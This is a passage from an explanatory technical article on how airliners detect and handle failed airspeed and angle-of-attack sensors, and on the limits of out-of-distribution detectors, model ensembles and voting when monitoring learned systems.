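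When the vanes disagree, the pilots lose the extra column force that MCAS provides near a stall and in tight turns. They also lose Speed Trim, an older 737 function that moves the tail to make changes in speed easier to feel. A caution light comes on, but the pilots don't have to do anything special.

The FAA says that the MAX would not meet its rules without MCAS, yet it allows the aircraft to continue a flight without it, because the rules require the correct column feel only when the systems are working. After a failure, the aircraft only has to be safe to fly and land. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft extensively and found that its basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS and Speed Trim. A light column is a problem only if the pilots also reach an unusually high angle of attack while flying by hand, whereas a false MCAS activation can endanger the aircraft in ordinary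 flight.

Airbus made the same choice when it designed its computers to drop protections after losing reliable air data. The choice is easier to justify on the MAX because MCAS does less than those protections do.

Even with MCAS switched off, a vane that reads too high can still shake one pilot's column and distort the speed and altitude shown on that side, although the calculated third angle that Boeing has since developed should help. For the MAX's return to service, the FAA made the AOA DISAGREE message work on every aircraft and linked it to the unreliable-airspeed checklist. That checklist now lets pilots look for a reliable speed without first consulting tables of pitch and thrust. The runaway-stabiliser procedure now lists controlling airspeed among the steps pilots must memorise, and it includes the advice, which the Ethiopian crew had needed, that flying more slowly makes the trim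 wheel easier to turn.

### How did the US rules change?

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For significant changes to an existing airliner, it directs the FAA to require a safety assessment that considers the effects of a failure on the whole aircraft and uses realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer has to update the assessment when the design changes again, and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. This addresses how MCAS grew from a 0.6-degree function into a 2.5-degree one. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

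A separate FAA rule on system safety assessments took effect in September 2024. It makes the criteria more consistent across aircraft systems, including flight controls, and sets stricter limits on hidden failures that could combine with a later failure to cause a catastrophe. Those limits would have made little difference to MCAS, because a single vane failure was enough to trigger it and caused symptoms from take-off, so it wasn't hidden.

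The FAA's 2024 guidance still lets analysts assume pilots will handle a failure that is recognisable and manageable. Whether a failure seems manageable depends on how the manufacturer tests it. A simulator trial that reproduces the tail movement but not the shaking control column or false airspeed readings could still make the task look easier than it is.

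## Can an aircraft keep its protections when air data fail?

When the airspeed measurements failed on Air France 447, the primary flight control computers (PRIMs) turned off the protections. An aircraft can instead calculate a missing value from measurements that still work, which engineers call analytical redundancy. Airbus now uses this method to keep a speed display and the autopilot available, and Boeing has added related checks to the 737 MAX. Airbus's upgrades to its older models, however, replace the lost stall protection with only a limit on pitch.

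### How can a computer tell that an airspeed is impossible?

An aircraft's lift equals its weight multiplied by the load factor, and it also depends on speed:

n × W = ½ρV² × S × C_L

Here n is the load factor, W the weight, ½ρV² the dynamic pressure and S the wing area. The lift coefficient, C_L, is the lift divided by the dynamic pressure and the wing area. It rises with angle of attack until the wing stalls.

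Take the BEA's example of an A330 at 35,000 feet whose indicated Mach number falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when a probe ices up. At 205 tonnes, the aircraft weighs about 2.01 million newtons, and its wing area is about 362 square metres. At Mach 0.8 the dynamic pressure is about 10,700 pascals, so level flight needs a lift coefficient of

2,010,000 / (10,700 × 362) ≈ 0.52.

At Mach 0.3 the dynamic pressure would be only 1,500 pascals, and the required lift coefficient would be about 3.7. No airliner wing can produce that with its flaps retracted. If the accelerometers still show 1 g, the wing is supporting the aircraft's weight, so the Mach reading must be wrong.

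This check doesn't depend on a majority. If two iced probes both indicate Mach 0.3 and a healthy one indicates 0.8, the healthy probe's reading fits the equation better.

However, it catches only large errors. If the wing can reach a lift coefficient of 1.5 with the flaps retracted, any false reading above about Mach 0.47 would pass, because the wing could in principle support the aircraft at that speed. To detect smaller errors, the computer needs the wing's actual lift coefficient, which requires the angle of attack. With the angle, the weight and the load factor, it can solve the equation for speed.

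#### How accurate is the calculated speed?

For an A330 in cruise, the BEA equates 1.5 degrees of angle of attack with about 40 knots, or roughly 27 knots per degree. A vane error of half a degree would shift the calculated speed by about 13 knots. Weight matters less, because speed varies with the square root of weight. A 5-tonne error in a weight of 205 tonnes would change the calculated speed by about 3 knots.

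Turbulence can cause larger errors because the vanes are near the nose and meet a gust slightly before the wing does. If the computer combined the vane angle with a load factor that was wrong by 0.2 g for that moment, the calculated speed could be off by about 26 knots. Averaging over a longer period reduces this error but delays the response to a real change in speed.

The lift equation also lets the computer solve for only one unknown. On flight 888T, the aircraft used it to calculate weight from airspeed and angle of attack, so frozen vanes produced a weight warning. If ice blocks the pitot probes and the vanes together, the computer cannot recover both airspeed and angle of attack from lift alone.

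#### Could the aircraft calculate its angle of attack without vanes?

In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is the difference between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going. At the end of Air France 447's flight, the aircraft was descending at 108 knots with a ground speed of 107 knots, so its path sloped down at about 45 degrees. Its nose was 16 degrees up, which made the angle of attack about 61 degrees. A 30-knot headwind would change that estimate to 54 degrees, and a 30-knot tailwind to 71. A computer could therefore have recognised the stall without valid airspeed or vane readings.

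The same method is not accurate enough to replace a vane in cruise. At a true airspeed of 462 knots, an undetected vertical wind of 8 knots shifts the estimated angle of attack by about one degree, and the A330's margin before the stall warning is only about 1.5 degrees.

### Airbus's first back-up speed display

Airbus had a back-up speed scale before the Air France 447 accident. Barthe (2007) presented it in Airbus's safety magazine as a way to reduce the crew's workload when the airspeed is unreliable. According to FlightGlobal, Airbus developed the scale after contaminated air data systems on A330s and A340s could not isolate the faulty information.

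The scale shows coloured bands instead of a speed in knots. Pilots keep the aircraft in the green band, between the red areas marked fast and slow. The bands are based on the angle of attack, and the altitude comes from GPS.

The crew has to switch off all three air data sources to make the scale appear, and they can use it only below 25,000 feet. Above that height, according to the Airbus procedure *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC*, they keep one source on so that the scale doesn't appear. The scale therefore wouldn't have helped the Air France 447 crew at 35,000 feet. It also gives the pilots information without restoring any protection.

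#### Malaysia Airlines 134

The scale proved useful on 18 July 2018, when a Malaysia Airlines A330 with 229 people on board took off from Brisbane at night with covers on all three pitot probes. An engineer had fitted them to keep out mud wasps, which build nests in probes there. ATSB's *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022) describes four later inspections that should have revealed the covers. Staff skipped two of them, and the captain only partly completed a third. During the other, an engineer saw the covers but forgot about them.

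The aircraft detected the fault early, and at 50 knots a red flag replaced the airspeed on both pilots' displays. The pilots then had 27 seconds before the aircraft was going too fast to abandon the take-off safely, but they did not act in time. The ATSB found that the alerts for unreliable airspeed during take-off were either unavailable or not prominent enough to make the problem and its importance obvious.

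At lift-off the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, so the angle-of-attack readings were discarded even though the aircraft was flying normally. Air France 447's stall warning had stopped because of the same rule. The primary flight control computers (PRIMs) rejected all three air data sources and reverted to alternate law.

The crew climbed to 11,000 feet and circled while they worked through the procedures. Like other crews, they started troubleshooting before completing the memory items. The back-up scale appeared once they had switched off the air data sources. Using the scale and guidance from air traffic control, they landed about an hour after take-off, and nobody was hurt.

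The ATSB called the scale "highly effective" in reducing the crew's workload, though the crew had clear weather, light winds and plenty of time below 25,000 feet. Because the air data were switched off, the crew had to lower the landing gear by gravity and could not steer the nose wheel on the runway. Lowering the gear this way left its doors open, and they were damaged on landing.

### What can newer Airbus systems keep working?

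Airbus's later system, the digital back-up speed, shows speed as a number. According to Airbus's *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, the computer calculates it from angle of attack, weight and load factor, to within 15 knots. A line through the last digit shows that the speed is approximate. The display works at all altitudes, and pilots can return to the normal speed if the probes clear. Pilots had to switch off the air data sources before they could use the older scale.

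The autopilot also no longer needs two measured airspeeds that agree. The computer can check a single remaining airspeed against the calculated one, so more functions survive:

| What remains | What the autopilot, autothrust and flight director can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One air data source | Keep working, including on a standard instrument approach | No automatic landing |
| Only the digital back-up speed | Keep working with targets that the pilots select | No automatic landing |
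| No air data or back-up speed | Hold height and heading, with thrust set to keep the speed well inside the safe range | Only with flaps and landing gear retracted |

The function in the last row could have held Air France 447 level until the probes cleared, sparing its crew the sudden switch to manual flight. But it would also give pilots even less practice at hand flying, which they still need when other failures disconnect the autopilot.

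Airbus has gone further on the A350, which monitors its air data and switches the speed display automatically. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) adds that an aircraft can obtain its airspeed from the engines, which are less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube. This second kind of airspeed measurement might survive a fault that disables the vanes.

#### A limit on pitch instead of angle of attack

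Airbus has also developed a protection for alternate law that limits how far the pilot can raise the nose when the flaps and landing gear are retracted. The maximum pitch depends on altitude and on whether the pilot is holding the stick back or has released it. The inertial sensors measure pitch, so an iced probe or frozen vane cannot corrupt the measurement.

This limit can slow the loss of speed in a climb like the one that began the Air France 447 accident. But Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) says it may delay a stall but does not prevent one. An aircraft can stall at a moderate pitch if it has too little thrust, and Air France 447's nose was only moderately high as it fell.

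Two other changes add warnings. A red "STALL" message now accompanies the audible stall warning, as the BEA had asked EASA to consider, and another alert activates when the bank angle exceeds 45 degrees in alternate or direct law.

#### How many aircraft have these upgrades?

In early 2026, most A330s still lacked them:

| Upgrade | A320 family | A330 | A380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot that survives more failures | 52% | 25% | 91% |
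| Digital back-up speed | 31% | 11% | In development |
| Pitch limit in alternate law | 20% | 0% | In development |

On aircraft with the right hardware, these are software changes that usually take less than five hours to install, and Airbus provides the software free. Airbus reports that faults trigger the digital back-up speed more than once a day across the fleet. It also reports that the autopilot upgrade cuts disconnections after system failures by 70 per cent. Most such disconnections came from failures or resets of the flight management system, which handles navigation, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the upgrade helps when air data fail.

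### Does the 737 MAX now have a third angle of attack?

The 737 MAX still has two vanes. EASA asked Boeing to consider a third, but separate computers on the 737 process the vane signals independently, and adding another sensor would have taken a large engineering effort. In September 2020, EASA's director said Boeing had agreed to install a digital equivalent. According to Cyprus Mail's *Europe lifts safety ban on Boeing 737 MAX jet* (2021), EASA dropped the demand for a "synthetic" sensor in January 2021 because Boeing had promised other ways to secure the data.

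EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains why the regulator wanted more than the MCAS redesign. Over decades of development, more of the 737's systems came to depend on angle of attack. If a single angle-of-attack vane fails, the crew eventually turns to the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and simulator tests confirmed that the original procedure gave them too much to do.

The resulting enhanced angle-of-attack system has been described in different ways. Broderick (2023), in *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, called it a third source of data, and US law calls it synthetic. In Boeing's own account, it consists of five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as physics would predict. Boeing has described three of the situations they cover:

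- As the nose lifts at take-off, the vane should briefly turn to a high angle.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should return to nearly zero.
- After a bird strike, a vane may swing to a very high angle and lose the current that heats it.

These monitors closely fit the two accidents. Lion Air 610's vane read far too high throughout, so it could not have returned to nearly zero. On Ethiopian 302, the vane's sudden jump and the anti-ice warning match the bird-strike pattern.

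When a monitor finds a fault, the system either blocks the reading or replaces it with a default value to keep the error from spreading to the speed and altitude displays. An "AOA FAIL" message identifies the failed vane for the pilots, which "AOA DISAGREE" could not do. But a default value cannot show that the wing is stalling, so the aircraft has to rely on the other vane to detect a stall. FlightGlobal reported that EASA also accepted a possible loss of some Speed Trim functions.

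Pilots can also use new switches to silence a false stall warning or overspeed alert. Canada's regulator had asked for the stall-warning switch because the warning's shaking and noise made it harder to fly the aircraft. The switches are a backup in case a fault gets past the monitors.

#### How strong is the evidence that it works?

Boeing's test pilots simulated failures in flight, and the monitors detected them. Engineers also searched several million flight records from the 737NG and MAX for angle-of-attack failures and concluded that the new monitors would have detected all of them.

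That is encouraging, but Boeing does not say how many failures there were. Even if the monitors had caught 100 out of 100, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If engineers used the same records to design the monitors, the test would also be easier than detecting new failures in service. Boeing does not give a false-alarm rate either, which matters because rejecting a healthy vane would leave the aircraft with only one.

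Two vanes that freeze at similar angles would be harder to detect. If the vanes froze later in the climb, as they did on Lufthansa 1829, the two take-off checks would already have passed. Boeing's description does not make clear whether the remaining monitors could catch this.

#### When will the MAX fleet have it?

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the first model with the system, on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this triggered two legal deadlines. From October 2027, the FAA will certify a new MAX to fly only if it has the enhanced system and the switches. From October 2029, no MAX may operate without them. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* confirms that Boeing must pay for the changes.

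Older aircraft need new wiring as well as software. Boeing began installing the wiring on new aircraft in 2022 and planned separate instructions so that airlines could wire existing aircraft before the full upgrade was ready.

In early December 2026, Canadian and European regulators were still reviewing the MAX 10. Transport Canada expected to finish in early 2027 (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*). Boeing had not yet delivered a MAX 10, so the system had no record in airline service.

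Boeing's 787 can show a synthetic airspeed, and Gate Checked describes it as already having a system similar to the synthetic sensor that EASA first wanted for the MAX. That sensor would have estimated the angle of attack from data such as wind, GPS position and the aircraft's movements. Such an estimate could replace the reading from a failed vane, whereas a monitor can only reject it.

### Could a neural network learn the calculation?

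To calculate a back-up speed from the lift equation, engineers must know how the wing's lift changes with angle of attack, Mach number and flap setting. Researchers have also trained neural networks to estimate air data from other measurements, such as acceleration, pitch, engine power and control-surface positions. The networks learn from normal flights, during which healthy probes and vanes provide the correct values, and can then estimate those values when a sensor fails.

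This could capture effects that a simple equation leaves out, such as the difference in airflow between the two sides of the nose. But a small average error can be misleading, because an A330 spends most of a long flight near one speed. Suppose a network has learned to output 272 knots regardless of its inputs. On cruise data that stay within 5 knots of that speed, its error would never exceed 5 knots. When Air France 447 slowed to 185 knots, it would have been wrong by 87 knots.

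A useful test has to include flights at unusual speeds, weights and angles of attack, and report the errors for each separately. Ordinary airline recordings contain very few stalls, so a network trained only on them would have to extrapolate during a stall, when a pilot most needs the answer. Physics-based models have a similar limit, which is why the BEA's simulation of Air France 447 covered less than a minute.

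A network that receives all three measured airspeeds during training will probably rely on them heavily, since they are almost always right. If ice then blocks the probes, its airspeed estimate may fall with the false readings. To provide an independent check on airspeed, designers have to exclude the pitot measurements from its inputs, even though that makes the estimate less accurate on every normal flight.

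## Can a learned system tell that its input is wrong?

An air data monitor compares several measurements of one physical quantity. It can also check them against physical limits, such as how fast an airliner can lose speed.

A monitor has much less to check against when a neural network looks for a runway in a camera image. The input is a single image made up of many numbers, nobody knows the right answer at that moment, and no physical law determines how dark or cluttered an image can be before the network fails. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional safety monitors rely on redundant sources, whereas computer vision has no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Rules about the network's internal values are a poor substitute, because engineers cannot easily tell what those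 values mean for safety.

Many monitors therefore check whether the input resembles the network's training data. An input that does not is an out-of-distribution input.

### How do detectors recognise an unfamiliar input?

Most detectors calculate a score for each input and flag the input if the score crosses a threshold. They differ mainly in where the score comes from.

The simplest use the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k and turns the scores into probabilities:

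p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The detector flags an input if the highest probability is low. But the probabilities always add up to one across the classes the network knows, even if none of them fits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the picture scores 6 for dog and 1 for cat, the network's output is "dog" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The detector can also make the opposite error and flag a familiar kind of photograph, because the photograph shows two known objects and the network divides the probability between their labels.

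A second family of detectors measures how far an input is from the training data. These detectors use features, the values the network calculates just before it chooses a class. Engineers record the average features of each class and how widely they vary. The detector measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest average, relative to that variation. For example, if there is one feature, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an input with a value of 18 is four standard deviations away.

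A distance score works only if the network has learned features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily. Given one familiar image and one image of a dog, the score would rank the dog as less familiar only 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

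A third approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and flag inputs on which they disagree. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that such an ensemble separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than two imitations that use fewer computing resources. However, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that measuring disagreement does not explicitly compare an input with the training inputs. If the networks have learned nearly the same solution, they will agree closely even when they are all wrong, much like two vanes frozen at the same angle. More training data can make this worse because, according to Li and colleagues, it makes the networks' solutions more alike.

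### How many unfamiliar inputs get through?

Adjusting a detector's threshold to miss fewer faults causes more false alarms. To compare detectors, researchers often set each threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar images it also accepts.

Li and colleagues did this with 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On average, confidence scores accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports almost the same figure for the highest-probability score. A newer detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model that links images with text, did much better on some kinds of image than on others:

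| Detector | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | ImageNet-1K | Average of four sets: wildlife, two of scenes, and textures | 60% |
| Image and text | ImageNet-1K | NINCO, a set fairly similar to ImageNet | 61% |
| Image and text | ImageNet-1K | Textures | 18% |
| Image and text | CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-100, similar photographs in other classes | 37% |
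| Image and text | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 0% |

A single score for detecting unfamiliar inputs means little unless the test set is known. A detector that rejects every handwritten digit can still accept more than a third of unfamiliar photographs that roughly resemble its training data.

False alarms also matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 40 per cent of unfamiliar frames and 5 per cent of familiar ones. In 100,000 frames, it will correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags will be correct.

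### Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong output?

A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's wrong outputs it rejects. They found that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

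Dario and colleagues tested this distinction on runway detection. They trained a small network on synthetic images of landings, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network made an error on about 20 per cent of them. Three monitors decided which images to reject:

- One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the range of approaches for which the system was meant to work.
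- One compared four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images.
- One compared the network's internal features with those from its correct detections.

The last column below gives the errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random. All figures are percentages of the whole test set.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
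|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of the images to do so, and rejecting that many at random would have caught almost as many errors. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The monitor of internal features did better, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

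The comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, because there are good reasons to reject an approach the system wasn't designed to handle, even if the network gets it right. But it confirms that unfamiliarity predicted error poorly on these images.

The results changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images. The monitor of image properties rejected every image and so caught all the errors, while the monitor of internal features caught only about one error in 17. The noise affected both the network and the features that the second monitor relied on, which makes this another common-cause failure. The image-property monitor was independent of the network, but it also rejected nearly every image with the lightest noise, though the network got two-thirds of them right.

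### Is it safer to wait for several flags in a row?

A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. The usual research threshold, which rejects 5 per cent of familiar images, would raise 1,800 an hour.

Raising an alarm only after k flags in a row reduces false alarms, but by much less if errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. If the errors are independent, there are about 36,000 × 0.01^k false alarms per hour. If the overall rate is still 1 per cent but a false flag on one frame makes a false flag on the next 90 per cent likely, the false flags come in about 36 runs an hour, and 36 × 0.9^(k−1) of those runs reach k frames.

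| Flags required in a row | False alarms per hour if errors are independent | False alarms per hour if 90% of false flags repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 360 | 36 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.036, or one in 28 hours | 29 |
| 5 | 0.0000036, or one in about 280,000 hours | 24 |

Requiring five flags in a row almost eliminates false alarms if the errors are independent, but removes only a third of them if the errors repeat. In that case, getting down to one false alarm an hour would take about 35 flags in a row, a delay of three and a half seconds.

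The 90 per cent is invented, and real frames are not independent. A camera records almost the same scene a tenth of a second later, so whatever caused the detector's error is probably still there. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on automated driving, contrasts two reasons why a system might misjudge another car's position. Errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, but an error caused by the car's reflective surface will continue. Dario and colleagues had a similar problem with their data. Images of the same runway were so alike that splitting them at random between training and validation would have made the validation too easy, so they kept each runway's images together.

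Waiting for several flags before raising an alarm also makes the detector miss more faults. Suppose it flags each unfamiliar frame with a probability of 40 per cent, independently, and a fault lasts for three frames. The detector will flag at least one of them 78 per cent of the time, but all three only 6 per cent of the time. If the rule requires five flags, a fault that lasts four frames cannot trigger it.

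Missing such a short fault may be acceptable if the controller can tolerate a few bad frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate above about 75 per cent did not reduce collisions further, and the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

Intermittent faults are harder to handle because every clean frame resets the count. A fault that keeps producing two flags and then a clean frame could continue indefinitely without triggering a rule that requires three flags in a row. The spikes on Qantas 72 were not rejected for the same reason. Counting three flags in any ten frames would catch this pattern, but even with independent errors, false alarms would rise from one every 28 hours to slightly more than one an hour.

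Another approach is to limit the chance of any false alarm during a whole flight. If each frame is tested independently, keeping that chance to 1 per cent over an hour allows only one false flag in 3.6 million frames. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence over time and raises an alarm when there is enough. Its designers can set the maximum chance of a false alarm for the whole episode in advance. That limit does not cover how many real faults the monitor will miss.

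### Can several models serve as voters?

If one network cannot reliably detect its own errors, several might outvote the one that is wrong. Software engineers had the same hope for ordinary programs, and *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested it. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing their work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random cases.

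The programs were individually very good, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the errors came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. They also stressed that they had tested only one application, and that voting might still help, though less than it would if the programs failed independently.

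Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written in three programming languages by different companies' AI models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when 115 such cases were expected. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake: they used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

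Voting in groups of three nevertheless cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that caused more than half of the individual failures. Voting did little about the shared errors. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times.

#### Do trained models make the same mistakes?

Trained models also share errors, even when their designs differ. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran five different networks on the same images from a driving simulator. On average, a single network was wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects, and all five were wrong on 4.4 per cent. If each had erred independently at a rate of 19.4 per cent, all five would have been wrong on only about 0.03 per cent of objects.

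Using different networks still reduced shared errors. Two networks from the same family, YOLOv5n and YOLOv11n, got the same 15 per cent of objects wrong, while FCOS and SSD, the pair with the least similar errors, shared errors on only 7 per cent. One network with five cameras got the same 10 per cent of objects wrong in all five views, so changing the network reduced shared errors more than moving the camera by up to 60 centimetres.

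But even if one of five networks is right, the system still has to work out which one. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output on a standard scale from 0 to 1. The best single network scored 0.588. Requiring two of four networks to agree raised the score to 0.609, but adding a fifth network and requiring three to agree lowered it to 0.559.

Some shared errors come from the input itself. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) found that five networks all misclassified the same photographs of skin lesions significantly more often than chance would explain. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, experienced dermatologists' agreement with the correct diagnosis fell from 0.61 on control images to 0.08 on a sample of these photographs. Some of the photographs were blurred, and a sixth network would receive the same blurred images, just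 as a third pitot probe flies through the same ice crystals as the first two.

Randomness in training explains only part of the overlap. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten kinds of classifier all mislabelled the same 1,779 pixels of a scene. Across four more random starting points, all ten still mislabelled 1,156 of those pixels every time.

#### How many votes are nine models worth?

Language models allow larger votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine models made errors on the same items. With n voters and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

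n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The average correlation can also make a group look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that on open-ended tasks the average correlation underestimated how often all the models failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. If all the models fail on the same 5 per cent of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95 per cent of the time.

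A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5 per cent of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, and a vote cannot correct an error that most of the models share.

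Getting the same answer from a model several times doesn't show that the answer is right. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six image-reading models on following a path and naming the colours along it. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in more capable models. Better models make fewer mistakes, so a vote among them may still be right more often, but the remaining mistakes are harder to detect by comparing answers.

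Disagreement is still useful because if two models give different positions for the same runway, at least one is wrong, and a monitor can act on that without knowing which. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both models may be wrong together. NASA's Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. Experiments already show that trained models often fail together at much higher rates than those.

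## What should a learned system do when it distrusts its input?

Detecting a doubtful input helps only if the system then does something safer than carrying on. The airliner cases show seven possible reactions, which differ in what they require and how long they stay safe.

| Reaction | What it needs | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last good value | A known limit on how fast the true value can change | Usually seconds |
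| Drop the source | Enough independent sources left over | Until the next fault |
| Use an estimate | Inputs that the fault has not affected | A whole flight if each estimate is calculated afresh, much less if errors add up |
| Reduce the system's authority | A limit on the total effect | Indefinitely, if the worst permitted output is harmless |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A controller that can work without the doubtful data | Minutes to hours |
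| Hand over to a person | Practice, clear information and time | As long as the person can cope, but only once they have understood the problem |
| Stop | A safe place to stop | Until something else needs that place |

### Carrying on with other data

On Qantas 72, holding the last good angle of attack for 1.2 seconds worked, but the flight computers then accepted an unchecked reading, which made the aircraft dive. A neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground using a camera could also hold its last position estimate when glare washes out the image. At 10 metres per second and 3 degrees off course, the aircraft drifts sideways by about 0.6 metres in 1.2 seconds and 5 metres in ten. The longest safe hold is the acceptable drift divided by the drift per second. The end of the hold doesn't show that the image has recovered, so the system needs to check the image then and react differently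 if it is still bad.

Dropping a source works well if the others are sound. An A330 with one iced pitot probe out of three flies almost as before, but on Lufthansa 1829 the computers dropped the only vane that worked. In a learned system, dropping a source can also create an out-of-distribution input, because a network trained on images from three cameras has never received two images and a blank. Engineers have to train and test the network with each camera missing, and with each pair missing if it must survive a second fault.

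Airbus's digital back-up speed shows that an estimate can replace a lost measurement. Iced pitot probes cannot affect it, and the computer recalculates it from scratch each time. By contrast, an estimate that adds up past motion gets worse with time. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 g too high, the calculated position is off by about 5 metres after ten seconds and 177 metres after a minute. A default value, like the one Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system sometimes uses, contains no information about the present. A learned system that fills gaps with typical values has the same weakness, and its output may still look normal.

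### Doing less

The original MCAS limited each movement of the tail but not the total. The redesign limited the total as well, and a learned controller needs the same kind of limit. Restricting each steering change to one degree does little if the controller can make ten changes in the same direction. Limits on authority work even when no monitor has noticed the fault, but they also restrict what the controller can do when it is right.

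Alternate 2B law, the reduced control law the A330 uses after losing all air data, is evidence in favor of switching to a simpler controller. It works without a reliable airspeed, and most of the aircraft in the BEA's study flew in an alternate law until the end of the flight. But it leaves the pilots to control thrust and roll and to avoid a stall. Designers therefore have to list everything the main controller was doing and decide what will do each job after the switch.

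### Giving up control

Malaysia Airlines 134 is the strongest example in favor of handing over to people, but its crew had a back-up speed scale, clear weather and an hour to work on the problem. The pilots on the two MAX accident flights took far longer to correct the trim than Boeing had assumed, and the Lufthansa crew needed almost an hour to find a solution. Something else has to keep the system safe until the person understands the problem, so the system has to start a handover with one of the other reactions.

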